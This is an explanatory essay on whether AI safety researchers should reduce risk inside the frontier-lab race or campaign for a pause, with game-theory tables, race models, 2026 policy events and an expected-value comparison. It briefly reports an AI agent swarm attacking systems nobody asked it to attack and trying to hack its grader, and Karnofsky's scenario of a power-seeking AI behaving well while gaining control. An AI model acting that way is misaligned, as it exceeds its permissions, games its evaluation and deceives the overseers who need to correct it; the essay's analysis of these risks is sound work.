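# Reducing AI risk during a race: why some safety researchers choose it over campaigning for a pause

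## What is the choice between reducing risk during the race and calling for a pause?

Several companies are competing to build AI systems that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and then systems that do it better. Some researchers think this could end in a catastrophe in which AI takes control from humanity or causes harm on a comparable scale. They disagree about what to do. Some campaign for a pause or a complete stop. Others would also like AI development to slow down but doubt that it will, so they work on making AI safer while the competition goes on, often at the companies whose products worry them.

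A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta are frontier developers, and Chinese firms compete with them. Their next goal is AI that does AI research. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of these companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Fortune, 2026). The statement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this automation had begun. He wrote that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had made progress drastically faster since roughly that summer, and that unchecked it could outrun people's ability to control the results.

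The fear rests mainly on *misalignment*, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Developers train a model rather than writing out its aims line by line, and they have only imperfect ways of checking what it has learned. In the July 2025 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy who now works at Anthropic, said that an AI that wanted power might do best by doing nothing wrong. It could stay helpful and honest while people put it in charge of more and more, and anyone looking for bad behavior would find none.

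A much cruder failure happened in 2026, in what Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. A swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. Amodei grants that the damage was minimal, but he worries that a more capable, equally misaligned swarm might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

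Estimates of the overall danger vary widely. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*, put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, or something similar, somewhere between 10% and 90% if developers built very powerful AI soon and on roughly the existing course. David Krueger, who helped establish the UK's AI Safety Institute, told an interviewer in Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab* that human extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course. These are personal judgments, and nobody has a method for measuring the true figure. The argument for slowing down depends only on the weaker premise that safety work takes time. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that people must have enough time at each stage to make the next stage's systems safe, even if AI does most of the safety research.

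But if one developer spends three extra months testing a model and its rivals do not, it may lose customers, investors and researchers to them. The *safety tax* of a safety measure is the money, speed or usefulness a developer gives up to adopt it. *Race conditions* exist when several developers or states each expect to lose something important if they slow down and the others do not. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that roughly 40% of the stock market depends on the AI story, and that American companies and policymakers fear handing the lead to China.

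### What people mean by a pause

The best-known proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter whose signers asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. But people use the word "pause" for plans that differ in who stops, what stops and when it starts again. David Manheim took part in a 2023 debate on the subject and came away surprised by how misleading the terms were. Many opponents, he thought, were rejecting something its supporters had not proposed. (The blogger Scott Alexander quotes him in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*.) The main options are these:

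- In a *unilateral pause*, one developer or country stops advancing its models while others continue. OpenAI did this briefly in 2026, when it paused training on its model GPT-6 Astra for a little more than two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. A developer with enough *lead time*, meaning months ahead of its nearest rival, can do this without falling behind. Carlsmith calls that "burning a lead".
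- A *partial pause* leaves out some countries, companies or kinds of progress. Karnofsky's example is a temporary ban on large training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, under which companies could still improve their algorithms, buy more chips and refine the models they had.
- A *conditional pause* is a commitment to stop if a stated danger sign appears before stated safeguards are ready. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP) of 2023, a set of published rules tying what its models can do to the safeguards they need, Anthropic named test results that would move a model up to "AI Safety Level 3". It undertook to have better protection against theft of the model by then, or else pause. Anthropic has since changed the policy.
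- In a *coordinated slowdown*, several developers or states slow down together under terms each can check. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has designed one called Plan A. Its central mechanism, as *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it, is an agreement among the parties to let each other see all their AI research.
- *Pacing* slows the growth of capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei proposed this in September 2026. Companies would go on training models but take adequate time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.
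- A *shutdown* halts development of the most powerful systems everywhere, with no fixed end date. In the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, also hosted by the Future of Life Institute, signers called for a prohibition on building AI of that kind until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and strong public support for going ahead.
- *Marginal risk reduction* lowers the chance of catastrophe by some amount from where it now stands, and need not involve any slowdown. Buck Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, imagines a careless company in a hurry, with ten employees who are seriously worried about misalignment, and asks what those ten could get done.

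Some of these options lie on a single scale. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes two ways to make a developer safer. Researchers can find measures that provide more safety for each bit of usefulness lost, or they can persuade the developer to give up more usefulness. At the far end of the second approach, the developer declines to train a model whose risks it cannot manage. Someone working today on safeguards that sacrifice little usefulness may therefore also want a pause, but think it is much harder to get.

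### The position of those who work within the race

Researchers who choose to reduce risk during the race do not all use the same words, but most of them would accept the following:

1. AI developed on roughly the present course carries a serious chance of catastrophe.
2. The world is moving too fast, and a global slowdown that governments actually enforced would lower that chance.
3. No such slowdown is on offer now, and if a cautious developer stopped alone, others would carry on.
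4. While that remains true, a worried person can usually lower the risk more by working on safety during the race than by stopping alone or by making an immediate pause their main cause.

Pause campaigners and the safety researchers who work on reducing risk during the race both fear the risks from AI and want a slowdown, but they disagree about what to do when nobody is offering one. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky said the goal should be to make the situation better, even if it cannot be made good. He wants companies to adopt safety measures they can use without losing the race. He also said he saw no way to get the risk down to a low level without government policy, so he does not present these measures as a solution.

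*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) arranges possible strategies by the political will each would need. With strong international cooperation, the world could take ten years to make a slow, controlled transition. If only the US government is willing, it might secure one to three years of lead time for safety work. A leading company acting without government help might have two to nine months of lead to use. If a company has almost no interest in the problem, a small internal team does what it can with a limited share of the computing power. On this view, a researcher can hope for the ten-year plan while working on the small team's problems. Campaigners reply that researchers can help create political will.

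Other people oppose a pause for different reasons, and don't need an argument for staying in the race despite the danger. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, complained in July 2026 that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", as reported in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The researcher Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that a pause would backfire, but she also thought that work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend) was going fairly well. Karnofsky believes that some developers simply want to win, and would accept a real chance of destroying the world for a chance at the most successful business in history.

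Amodei only partly fits the position. He accepts that the danger is serious and now wants a slower pace, but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that he thinks developers can build it safely. By contrast, Karnofsky would have welcomed a pause in 2023 if the choice had been his.

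### How the argument began

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022), who runs the research group AI Impacts, complained that people worried about AI had rejected slowing it down without much thought. Grace pointed to a double standard in which the same people would spend decades on the enormous technical problem of building a safe superintelligence but dismissed coordination between companies and countries as too ambitious.

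The open letter came three months later, on March 22, 2023, and brought the idea of a pause to wide public attention. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but the companies did not pause. Six months later, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute who organized the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom".

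That September the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, hosted a debate on pausing. All the participants thought AI was dangerous. Astral Codex Ten noted that nobody could be found to defend the six-month pause, even though thousands had just signed a letter calling for it, because many had signed as a compromise between positions they liked better. Manheim wanted a pause until a regulator modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration was running. Rob Bensinger defended a total stop. Others preferred to pause just before AI became dangerous, when researchers would have the best models to study and would gain the most from extra time.

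Karnofsky and Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, published their views the following month. Karnofsky's ideal went far beyond the open letter. If everyone shared his beliefs, there would be a global pause, backed by regulation, on making general AI more capable, on algorithmic discoveries that could contribute significantly to its capabilities, and on building more of the specialized chips used to train it. Once developers could see how to go a little further with negligible risk, they would do so and then pause again. The whole process might take decades.

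He was much less sure about the pauses that campaigning might actually produce. He thought a US law against training runs larger than those of the leading models would probably be good if the public broadly backed it, even with no international enforcement at first. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad, because it would be unevenly enforced and likely to lapse with the next change of party. He held both opinions with little confidence.

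Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, agreed that a lasting, global and enforced pause that also covered hardware would cut risk further than any company's own policy. He thought a pause on large training runs in the West alone would have a "more ambiguous" effect. He did not want the ideal pause to be the only option, and put his effort into conditional pauses and regulation. He thought very good scaling policies might cut the risk tenfold. He explained in the discussion below the post that this figure assumed international coordination to regulate AI, so we can infer little from it about what companies can achieve by themselves.

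By 2026 the heads of the companies were asking for a slower pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk backed Amodei's September proposal. Altman and Amodei had not signed the 2023 letter, and Amodei still thinks a pause then would have made little sense. He wrote that the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, and compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. But Karnofsky had written in 2023 that researchers could already learn a huge amount from those models.

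### Who is on each side

Several of the best-known people who favor working within the race have money at stake. Amodei runs Anthropic. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, disclosed in 2023 that through her he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and joined Anthropic in 2025. He told 80,000 Hours that nobody would see him as neutral wherever he worked, and that they would be right not to. Carlsmith moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in November 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he listed salary, company equity and the views of colleagues as things that could distort his judgment. He thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, but is less sure of this than he would like to be.

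Readers have good reason to discount what these three say about the value of Anthropic, but the wider reasoning does not depend on them. Shlegeris and Greenblatt work at Redwood Research, a non-profit that trains no frontier models, and they also plan for the case where companies will not slow down.

The opponents include Grace, Krueger, Tegmark and Holly Elmore, who in 2023 led protests at Meta's San Francisco office and urged worried researchers to take their case to voters. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want a treaty to halt AI development. They cite the Allies' mobilization of 60 to 80 million people in the Second World War as evidence that humanity can manage efforts of that size. Carlsmith takes their comparison seriously and supports building the means to slow AI down, but he rejects the advice that safety researchers should give up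 technical work and turn almost entirely to restraint.

Manheim concluded after the 2023 debate that the two sides disagreed mostly about predictions and little about values. One of those predictions came up again as soon as "Pacing the Frontier" appeared. Its signers conceded that no company or country would slow down unilaterally. A former Microsoft executive replied, "It is their company. They could just stop," according to The Next Web.

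## Would rivals slow down if the cautious developers did?

Any of these companies could stop tomorrow, as the former Microsoft executive said, but how much good that would do depends on how its rivals responded. Many people who worry about AI assume that every developer would like to go more slowly and hurries only because the others do. If so, a company that keeps racing is part of the problem, because stopping would make it easier for the rest to stop. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours in July 2025 that he found this view "really weird".

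Karnofsky thinks too many players do not want to slow down. Some do not believe in the risks, others think the stakes are much lower than he does, and a few may not care. If Anthropic announced that it was leaving the race, he expects the others would say "This is awesome!", because they would have a better chance of winning and of hiring people who want to work at the frontier. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether the others might feel a little less pressure with one of perhaps five leading companies gone. Karnofsky answered that progress would slow, but mostly because fewer people would be working on it.

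He then imagined that everyone in the world who roughly shares his view that AI is extremely dangerous and that the world should move a lot more slowly stayed away from AI companies and any work on capabilities. He expects that progress would slow slightly, because the remaining players would take up the investment and a lot of the talent. He would welcome the slowdown in itself but thinks the overall result would be bad, since he believes that only a competitive frontier developer can do certain things to reduce risk.

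The thought experiment also bears on an argument from non-causal decision theory, in which a person considers what people who reason the same way will choose, as well as what the choice will cause. If two near-identical people face the same dilemma, each can expect the other to choose as they do, so each should pick the option they want both to take. On this reasoning, a worried researcher should leave AI development because similar researchers would leave too. Karnofsky accepts this way of thinking about something like littering, but he sees little or no correlation between his own decision to leave the race and the decisions of people who want to win it. The worried researchers might well all leave together, but his thought experiment already assumes that they do.

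So he doesn't think a worried person who joins the race is defecting on anyone. He compares them to someone fighting off tigers in the wilderness, who has not defected in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Three versions of the game

Suppose a cautious developer and one rival each choose whether to slow down or race. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is the cautious developer's ranking of the outcome and the second is the rival's, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

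The *prisoner's dilemma* is the game that people usually have in mind:

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival slows | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Cautious developer slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Cautious developer races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The cautious developer does better by racing whatever the rival does (4 rather than 3 if the rival slows down, 2 rather than 1 if it races). The same is true for the rival, so both race and get 2, though both would get 3 if they slowed down together. This outcome is an *equilibrium*, meaning neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. An enforceable agreement to slow down would make both better off, so the cautious developer should look for one.

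Karnofsky is describing a different game, in which the rival is committed to racing:

| Committed rival | Rival slows | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Cautious developer slows** | 4, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **Cautious developer races** | 3, 1 | 2, 3 |

This rival also races whatever the cautious developer does, but it prefers a race between the two of them (3) to a joint slowdown (2). An agreement to slow down, which would benefit both players in a prisoner's dilemma, would leave this rival worse off. The cautious developer would slow down if the rival did. Since the rival won't, the cautious developer races too (2), because stopping alone is worse (1).

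Karnofsky ranks those last two outcomes this way, but someone who thinks one more racer adds more danger than its safety work removes would reverse them. On that ranking, the cautious developer should stop even though nobody will follow. So people can agree that the rival is committed to racing and still disagree about what the cautious developer should do. To settle that, they would need to estimate how likely a catastrophe is with and without the cautious developer in the race.

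A pause can still be worth pursuing when a rival is committed to racing, because a law binds companies that would never slow down voluntarily. Pause campaigners can fairly argue that the more such companies there are, the more the world needs a mandatory pause.

In a *trust game*, both sides would stop if they could be sure of each other:

| Trust game | Rival slows | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
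| **Cautious developer slows** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Cautious developer races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In a trust game, each developer does best by matching its rival. Both slowing and both racing are equilibria, and which one they reach depends on what they expect of each other. If the payoffs are treated as amounts rather than rankings, slowing is the better choice when the chance that the rival will slow is above one half. Raising the payoff for a joint slowdown from 4 to 10 lowers that threshold to one in eight. If instead the payoff for slowing alone falls from 1 to −10, the threshold rises to about 92%. The cautious developer's most useful work is to assure rivals that it will slow and to get the same assurance from them, for example by letting rivals inspect its research.

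### What formal models of the race show

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the first formal model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a ceiling μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, so safety slows it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

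Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, where *e* is its enmity toward the other teams. But the cut also adds danger in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happen one time in *n* when there are *n* teams. The two effects balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is larger than *en*. When μ and *e* are both 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If enmity is halved, the risk falls to zero with two teams and to 60% with five.

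Information about capability increases the risk. When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader can take only as much care as its lead allows, so a close second forces it to cut corners. For two teams with μ and *e* at 1, the risk rises from 50% with no information to 67%. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they make it safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. This is because only weak teams then take big risks, and with many teams the winner is seldom weak.

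The formula gives a more encouraging answer than Karnofsky's about a single company's withdrawal. When nobody knows anyone's capability and μ and *e* are both 1, going from five teams to four lowers the risk from 80% to 75%, and going from three to two lowers it from 67% to 50%. But every team in the model fears disaster equally, so the model doesn't cover the case that worries Karnofsky, in which the company that leaves is the one that would have taken the most care.

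In more recent models, which include time, delay itself can make AI safer. In Gan's (2026) *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three companies decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any company wipes out all three companies' potential gains, and a company that reaches the end of the period earlier has a better chance of a commercial prize. When the companies race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule on research spending, the period lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%.

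These figures illustrate a scenario and are not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of competition so that the racing companies would choose to spend half their computing power on research. We can therefore use the model to work out how strong competition must be if companies race that hard, but not whether they do. It must be very strong. Without a prize to win, a company would accept a month's delay if it cut *cumulative hazard*, the monthly danger added up over the whole period, by about 0.75 percentage points. The racing companies turn down delays that would cut it by up to 8.3 points.

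When one of the three companies in Gan's model adopts the slower pace alone, the other two slow down only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the benefit of a common rule. This result is less bleak than the one in "This is awesome!", though Gan warns that the rivals' response depends on how the prize works and may not reinforce the first company's restraint. In the same model, if every company published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

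In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two companies that care only about profit would hold back without a government telling them to. Each company can change its speed at any moment. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate. Once the more advanced company goes above it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. If it is intermediate, either outcome is possible. If it is high, joint restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not.

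In the pacing equilibrium, a company that is behind always races until it catches up, while the leader goes a certain distance past the safety threshold and then waits. So if a leading developer paused and its rivals sped up, that would not prove Karnofsky right, because rivals willing to stop once they caught up would also speed up at first. However, pacing is harder to sustain in the model if companies can hide what they have built until they release it, because a cheat can build up a lead before anyone responds. And two companies that are level but already too far past the threshold keep racing.

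Both companies in this model know how large the danger is. Real developers act on their own estimates, and one that thinks the danger is small will presumably behave as if it were in the low-risk case, where everyone races. Whether the AI race is a coordination problem therefore depends largely on what rivals believe about the danger, and those beliefs can change.

### Would stopping hand the lead to China?

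A US law could make unwilling American companies slow down, but it would not bind Chinese ones. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote after the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* that a pause by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It noted that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had just announced a roadmap toward superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

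The race is usually described as a prisoner's dilemma between two states. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a catastrophe would hurt both states whoever caused it, so the harm appears in both their payoffs and cancels out when each decides whether to hurry, leaving only the fear of coming second. But this holds only if a state's own restraint does little to make a catastrophe less likely. In Gan's model, each company's speed adds to the danger, so each still has a reason to slow down, although it counts only part of the harm.

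In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) show how a government could choose to race despite knowing the danger. Suppose US officials see a 10% chance that building superintelligence would end in a loss of control. They also see a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not, which they consider just as bad as losing control. They will build it because that seems to them the smaller risk.

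In reply, Katzke and Futerman accept the premise of those who want to race, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and draw three consequences from it. First, a rival that saw this coming would have reason to attack data centers and chip factories before the project was finished. Second, a system able to overpower the armies of great powers could also overpower the state that built it. To give such an advantage, it would have to improve extremely fast, which is when control is hardest. Third, even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens, so winning the race could end democracy in the United States. A state that believes the premise should therefore prefer that nobody builds superintelligence. If its rival also believes it, the two are in a trust game.

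Inspections would not have to be perfect in that case, because neither side would want to cheat unless it thought the other was cheating. Katzke and Futerman expect other states could easily see the huge data centers such a project would need. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to do it with far less computing power. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. If so, the 20% in the example is partly due to American policy.

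*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an all-out race would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on essential safety research.

This is a good argument against a crash program to build superintelligence for military dominance. It is weaker against leaders who want to stay ahead in AI for ordinary commercial and military reasons and think loss of control is a fantasy, because they do not accept its premise. The premise also makes it dangerous to stop alone. If superintelligence is militarily decisive, a rival that continues could dominate a state that stops. As in the −10 example, a player with that much to lose needs to be very sure that the other side will stop too.

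The disagreement is partly about numbers, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tries to show which ones matter. In its model, two states each choose to pause or to race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The result depends on how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains, how uncertain it is that anyone can build superintelligence, and how bad each state thinks a loss of control would be. If both think it would be bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. If they care more about the rival getting there first, both race, and they are most tempted to do so when they are nearly level. Between these two cases is a trust game, in which each state would pause only if it expected the other to. In a fourth case, the leading state pauses and the one behind takes the opportunity to race.

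Roussel and colleagues think fear of losing control of AI is growing. They cite open letters and polls, including one in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Two of the seven authors list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which organized several of those letters and polls. Roussel and colleagues concede that there currently seems to be little room for a pause. The larger weakness is that their evidence is about the views of scientists and the public, while the result of their model depends on the states' own estimates.

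### What rivals and governments did in September 2026

Leaders of other AI companies responded favorably to Amodei's essay of September 12, which is some evidence of what the main players wanted. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and said OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, according to Mint's *Trump dismisses concerns over growing AI risks*. He also promised to match Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Musk, who runs xAI, wrote, "Dario is right." Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, were also in favor.

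Others in the industry were hostile. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dismissed the risks as overblown. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, suspected the companies of wanting rules that would hold back newer competitors. He said he would support any company that slowed down because its own unreleased models were frightening, but told companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission."

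Karnofsky had said that a coordination problem was "not at all what's going on in AI". That now looks too strong for the leading American companies. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all said they wanted to go more slowly, which someone committed to racing has no obvious reason to say. But Amodei had asked everyone to slow down together and had not withdrawn from the race, so nobody learned how rivals would react to a company that did. It is also easy to endorse a slowdown that depends on others. Musk signed the 2023 letter and then built a frontier developer of his own.

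These statements also don't show whether the companies are in a trust game or a prisoner's dilemma, because in both, every player would rather all slow down than all race, and can sincerely say so. In a trust game, a company that is confident the others have slowed will slow too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it will keep racing unless somebody can catch and punish it.

The statements do affect Karnofsky's thought experiment. He expected only a slight slowdown if all the worried people left, which makes sense if they are a minority at the leading companies. The slowdown would be much larger if the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were all among the worried and could take their companies with them. That is a big assumption, because a chief executive who backs a slower pace may not share Karnofsky's view of the danger, and investors could replace one who tried to stop.

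The US government's position was much clearer. On September 13 Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" and blamed "negative forces" for warnings about things that would not happen (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). The next day he called the companies' concerns "a hoax". After meeting Chinese president Xi Jinping in Washington later that month, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and was ahead by at least a year (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He added that "they want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot".

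This fits the committed rival better than the prisoner's dilemma. A government in a prisoner's dilemma would want a joint slowdown but fear that the other side would cheat. Trump treated a slowdown as giving up the United States' lead, and he doesn't believe in the catastrophe that would justify doing so. His preference would probably change if he came to see the danger differently.

China's position is less clear. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* reports that the Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" meant to hold back Chinese AI. But Amodei had also urged the United States to tighten its controls on chip exports to China, so the criticism may not reflect Beijing's view of a slowdown on equal terms. In AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), Trump says that he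 wants to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China does too, while Xi speaks only of keeping AI "always under human control". Their summit produced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue due by November, but neither government agreed to slow down.

On September 29 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed an accord at the White House. They committed to internal controls, a team to check those controls, outside audits and oversight by their boards, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord has no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model it does not slow the race at all, because each company still gains as much as before by going faster. The missing speed limit is weak evidence of what the companies would have accepted, though, because Trump also signed the accord and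 had spent the month refusing to slow down.

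## How does the expected-value comparison work?

What rivals and governments would do affects how much good a cautious person can do by each route. A researcher can use their career either to make AI safer while companies compete or to help slow or stop the competition. Either choice would change the chance of catastrophe by a tiny amount. The *expected value* of a choice is the sum of the changes in risk it might cause, each multiplied by its probability. The researcher should then prefer the choice with the larger expected reduction in risk. People on both sides argue as if they had done this calculation, though few write it down.

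### The formula

The sum needs three levels of risk:

- *R* is the chance of catastrophe if the race continues.
- *L* is the chance of catastrophe under a lasting slowdown, which binds the main developers and gives safety work time to catch up.
- *F* is the chance of catastrophe after a failed pause, which ends too early or leaves out important developers. People who favor working within the race usually think *F* is higher than *R*, partly because chips and ideas would pile up during the pause and allow a sudden jump afterward.

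Work during the race is worth

*q* × (*c* − *s*)

where *q* is the chance that the race continues, *c* is the risk that the work removes, and *s* is the risk that it adds by speeding up AI development. A safety researcher at a frontier developer may add some risk by making the company's models more useful, which brings in money for the next ones. The formula counts the work only if the race continues, which is a little unfair, because some safety research would also help during a slowdown.

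Campaigning for a pause is worth

*x*(*R* − *L*) − *y*(*F* − *R*)

where *x* is the amount by which the campaign raises the chance of a lasting slowdown and *y* is the amount by which it raises the chance of a failed pause. Both are increases. If governments have a 20% chance of agreeing on a lasting slowdown whether or not anyone campaigns for it, *x* is zero. And someone who thinks a short pause is better than none will put *F* below *R*, in which case even failed pauses count in favor of campaigning.

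### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not measured. Suppose the risk is 40% if the race continues, 10% under a lasting slowdown and 45% after a failed pause. Suppose also that the race continues in 90% of cases, and that work during the race removes 0.3 percentage points more risk than it adds. That work then reduces expected risk by 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 points.

Suppose also that a campaign using the same people and money would raise the chance of a failed pause by 2 percentage points. That would increase the risk by 2% of the 5-point gap between *F* and *R*, or 0.1 points. The campaign would then have to offset 0.27 + 0.1 = 0.37 points. Since a lasting slowdown would remove 30 points, the campaign is the better choice if it raises the chance of one by more than 0.37 / 30, or about 1.2 percentage points.

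Other assumptions move the break-even point a long way:

| Assumptions | Value of work during the race (points) | Cost of failed pauses (points) | Campaigning wins if it adds more than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 0.27 | 0.10 | 1.2% |
| Risk after a failed pause is 60% | 0.27 | 0.40 | 2.2% |
| Work during the race makes no net cut | 0 | 0.10 | 0.3% |
| Risk under a lasting slowdown is 30% | 0.27 | 0.10 | 3.7% |
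| Risk is 80% in a race and 85% after a failed pause | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.5% |

Two people can therefore agree that a campaign would add 2 percentage points to the chance of a lasting slowdown and still choose different careers. The one who puts the risk after a failed pause at 45% should campaign, and the one who puts it at 60% should do safety research.

A campaign can also do harm overall if it raises the chance of a failed pause by too much relative to the chance of a lasting slowdown. With *F* at 45%, the first increase would have to be more than six times the second. With *F* at 60%, one and a half times is enough. Campaigners who insist on an enforced, international pause are in effect trying to keep this ratio low, since a loose national pause is easier to win but more likely to fail.

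The numbers would suit a program of perhaps a thousand people, since no single person lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.3 points. One person's share of every quantity, including the damage from failed pauses, would be about a thousandth, so the same choice comes out ahead.

The comparison depends on how many people are already doing each kind of work. The first few researchers on a neglected problem usually achieve more than the thousandth, and the same is presumably true of campaigners. The comparison is therefore about what the next person should do, and a community that followed it would probably have people doing both. The formula also leaves out how each kind of work affects the other. Safety researchers may make a pause more likely by finding evidence of danger, or less likely by making the companies look responsible.

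Because the inputs are so rough, the answer for a particular person may depend more on what that person is good at. When 80,000 Hours asked Karnofsky whether people should push for incremental improvements or for a big shift in how governments treat AI, he said he would default to personal fit.

### Greenblatt's five plans

The worked example has a single figure for the risk in a race, but some races are much more careful than others. In Greenblatt's scheme, the plans run from A, which needs the most political will, to E, which needs the least:

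| Plan | Who is willing to act | What safety work has to draw on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Many states, cooperating closely | About ten years, with heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled transition |
| B | The US government | One to three years of lead time |
| C | The leading AI company | Two to nine months of lead time |
| D | A small team inside a company that has little interest | A limited share of the company's computing power |
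| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

Greenblatt estimated the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. The gap is 68 points, more than twice the 30 points in the worked example. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would lower the overall risk by 0.68 points, two and a half times the reduction from work during the race in the example.

Although this sounds like an argument for campaigning, Greenblatt concluded that most effort should go into Plans C and D, and stressed how much depends on the staff and leaders of AI companies. The reasoning depends on what an extra researcher could achieve under each plan and how likely that plan is. Research that helps only under Plan A is wasted unless many states cooperate, and if they do, there are at most 7 points of risk left to remove. Under Plan E the risk is enormous, but hardly anyone is in a position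 to use the research, so it is more useful to create political will. Under Plans C and D, somebody inside a company will put a good idea into practice, and there is still plenty of risk for it to reduce.

Under both Plan C and Plan D, the company eventually relies on a *handoff*, in which AI systems take over most of the safety research from people. Under Plan C, the company's leaders spend their few months of lead reaching the handoff quickly, and Greenblatt expects the result to be "janky". Under Plan D, the small team tries to get as much safety research as it can out of the AI systems and prepares for a handoff that is at least plausibly safe.

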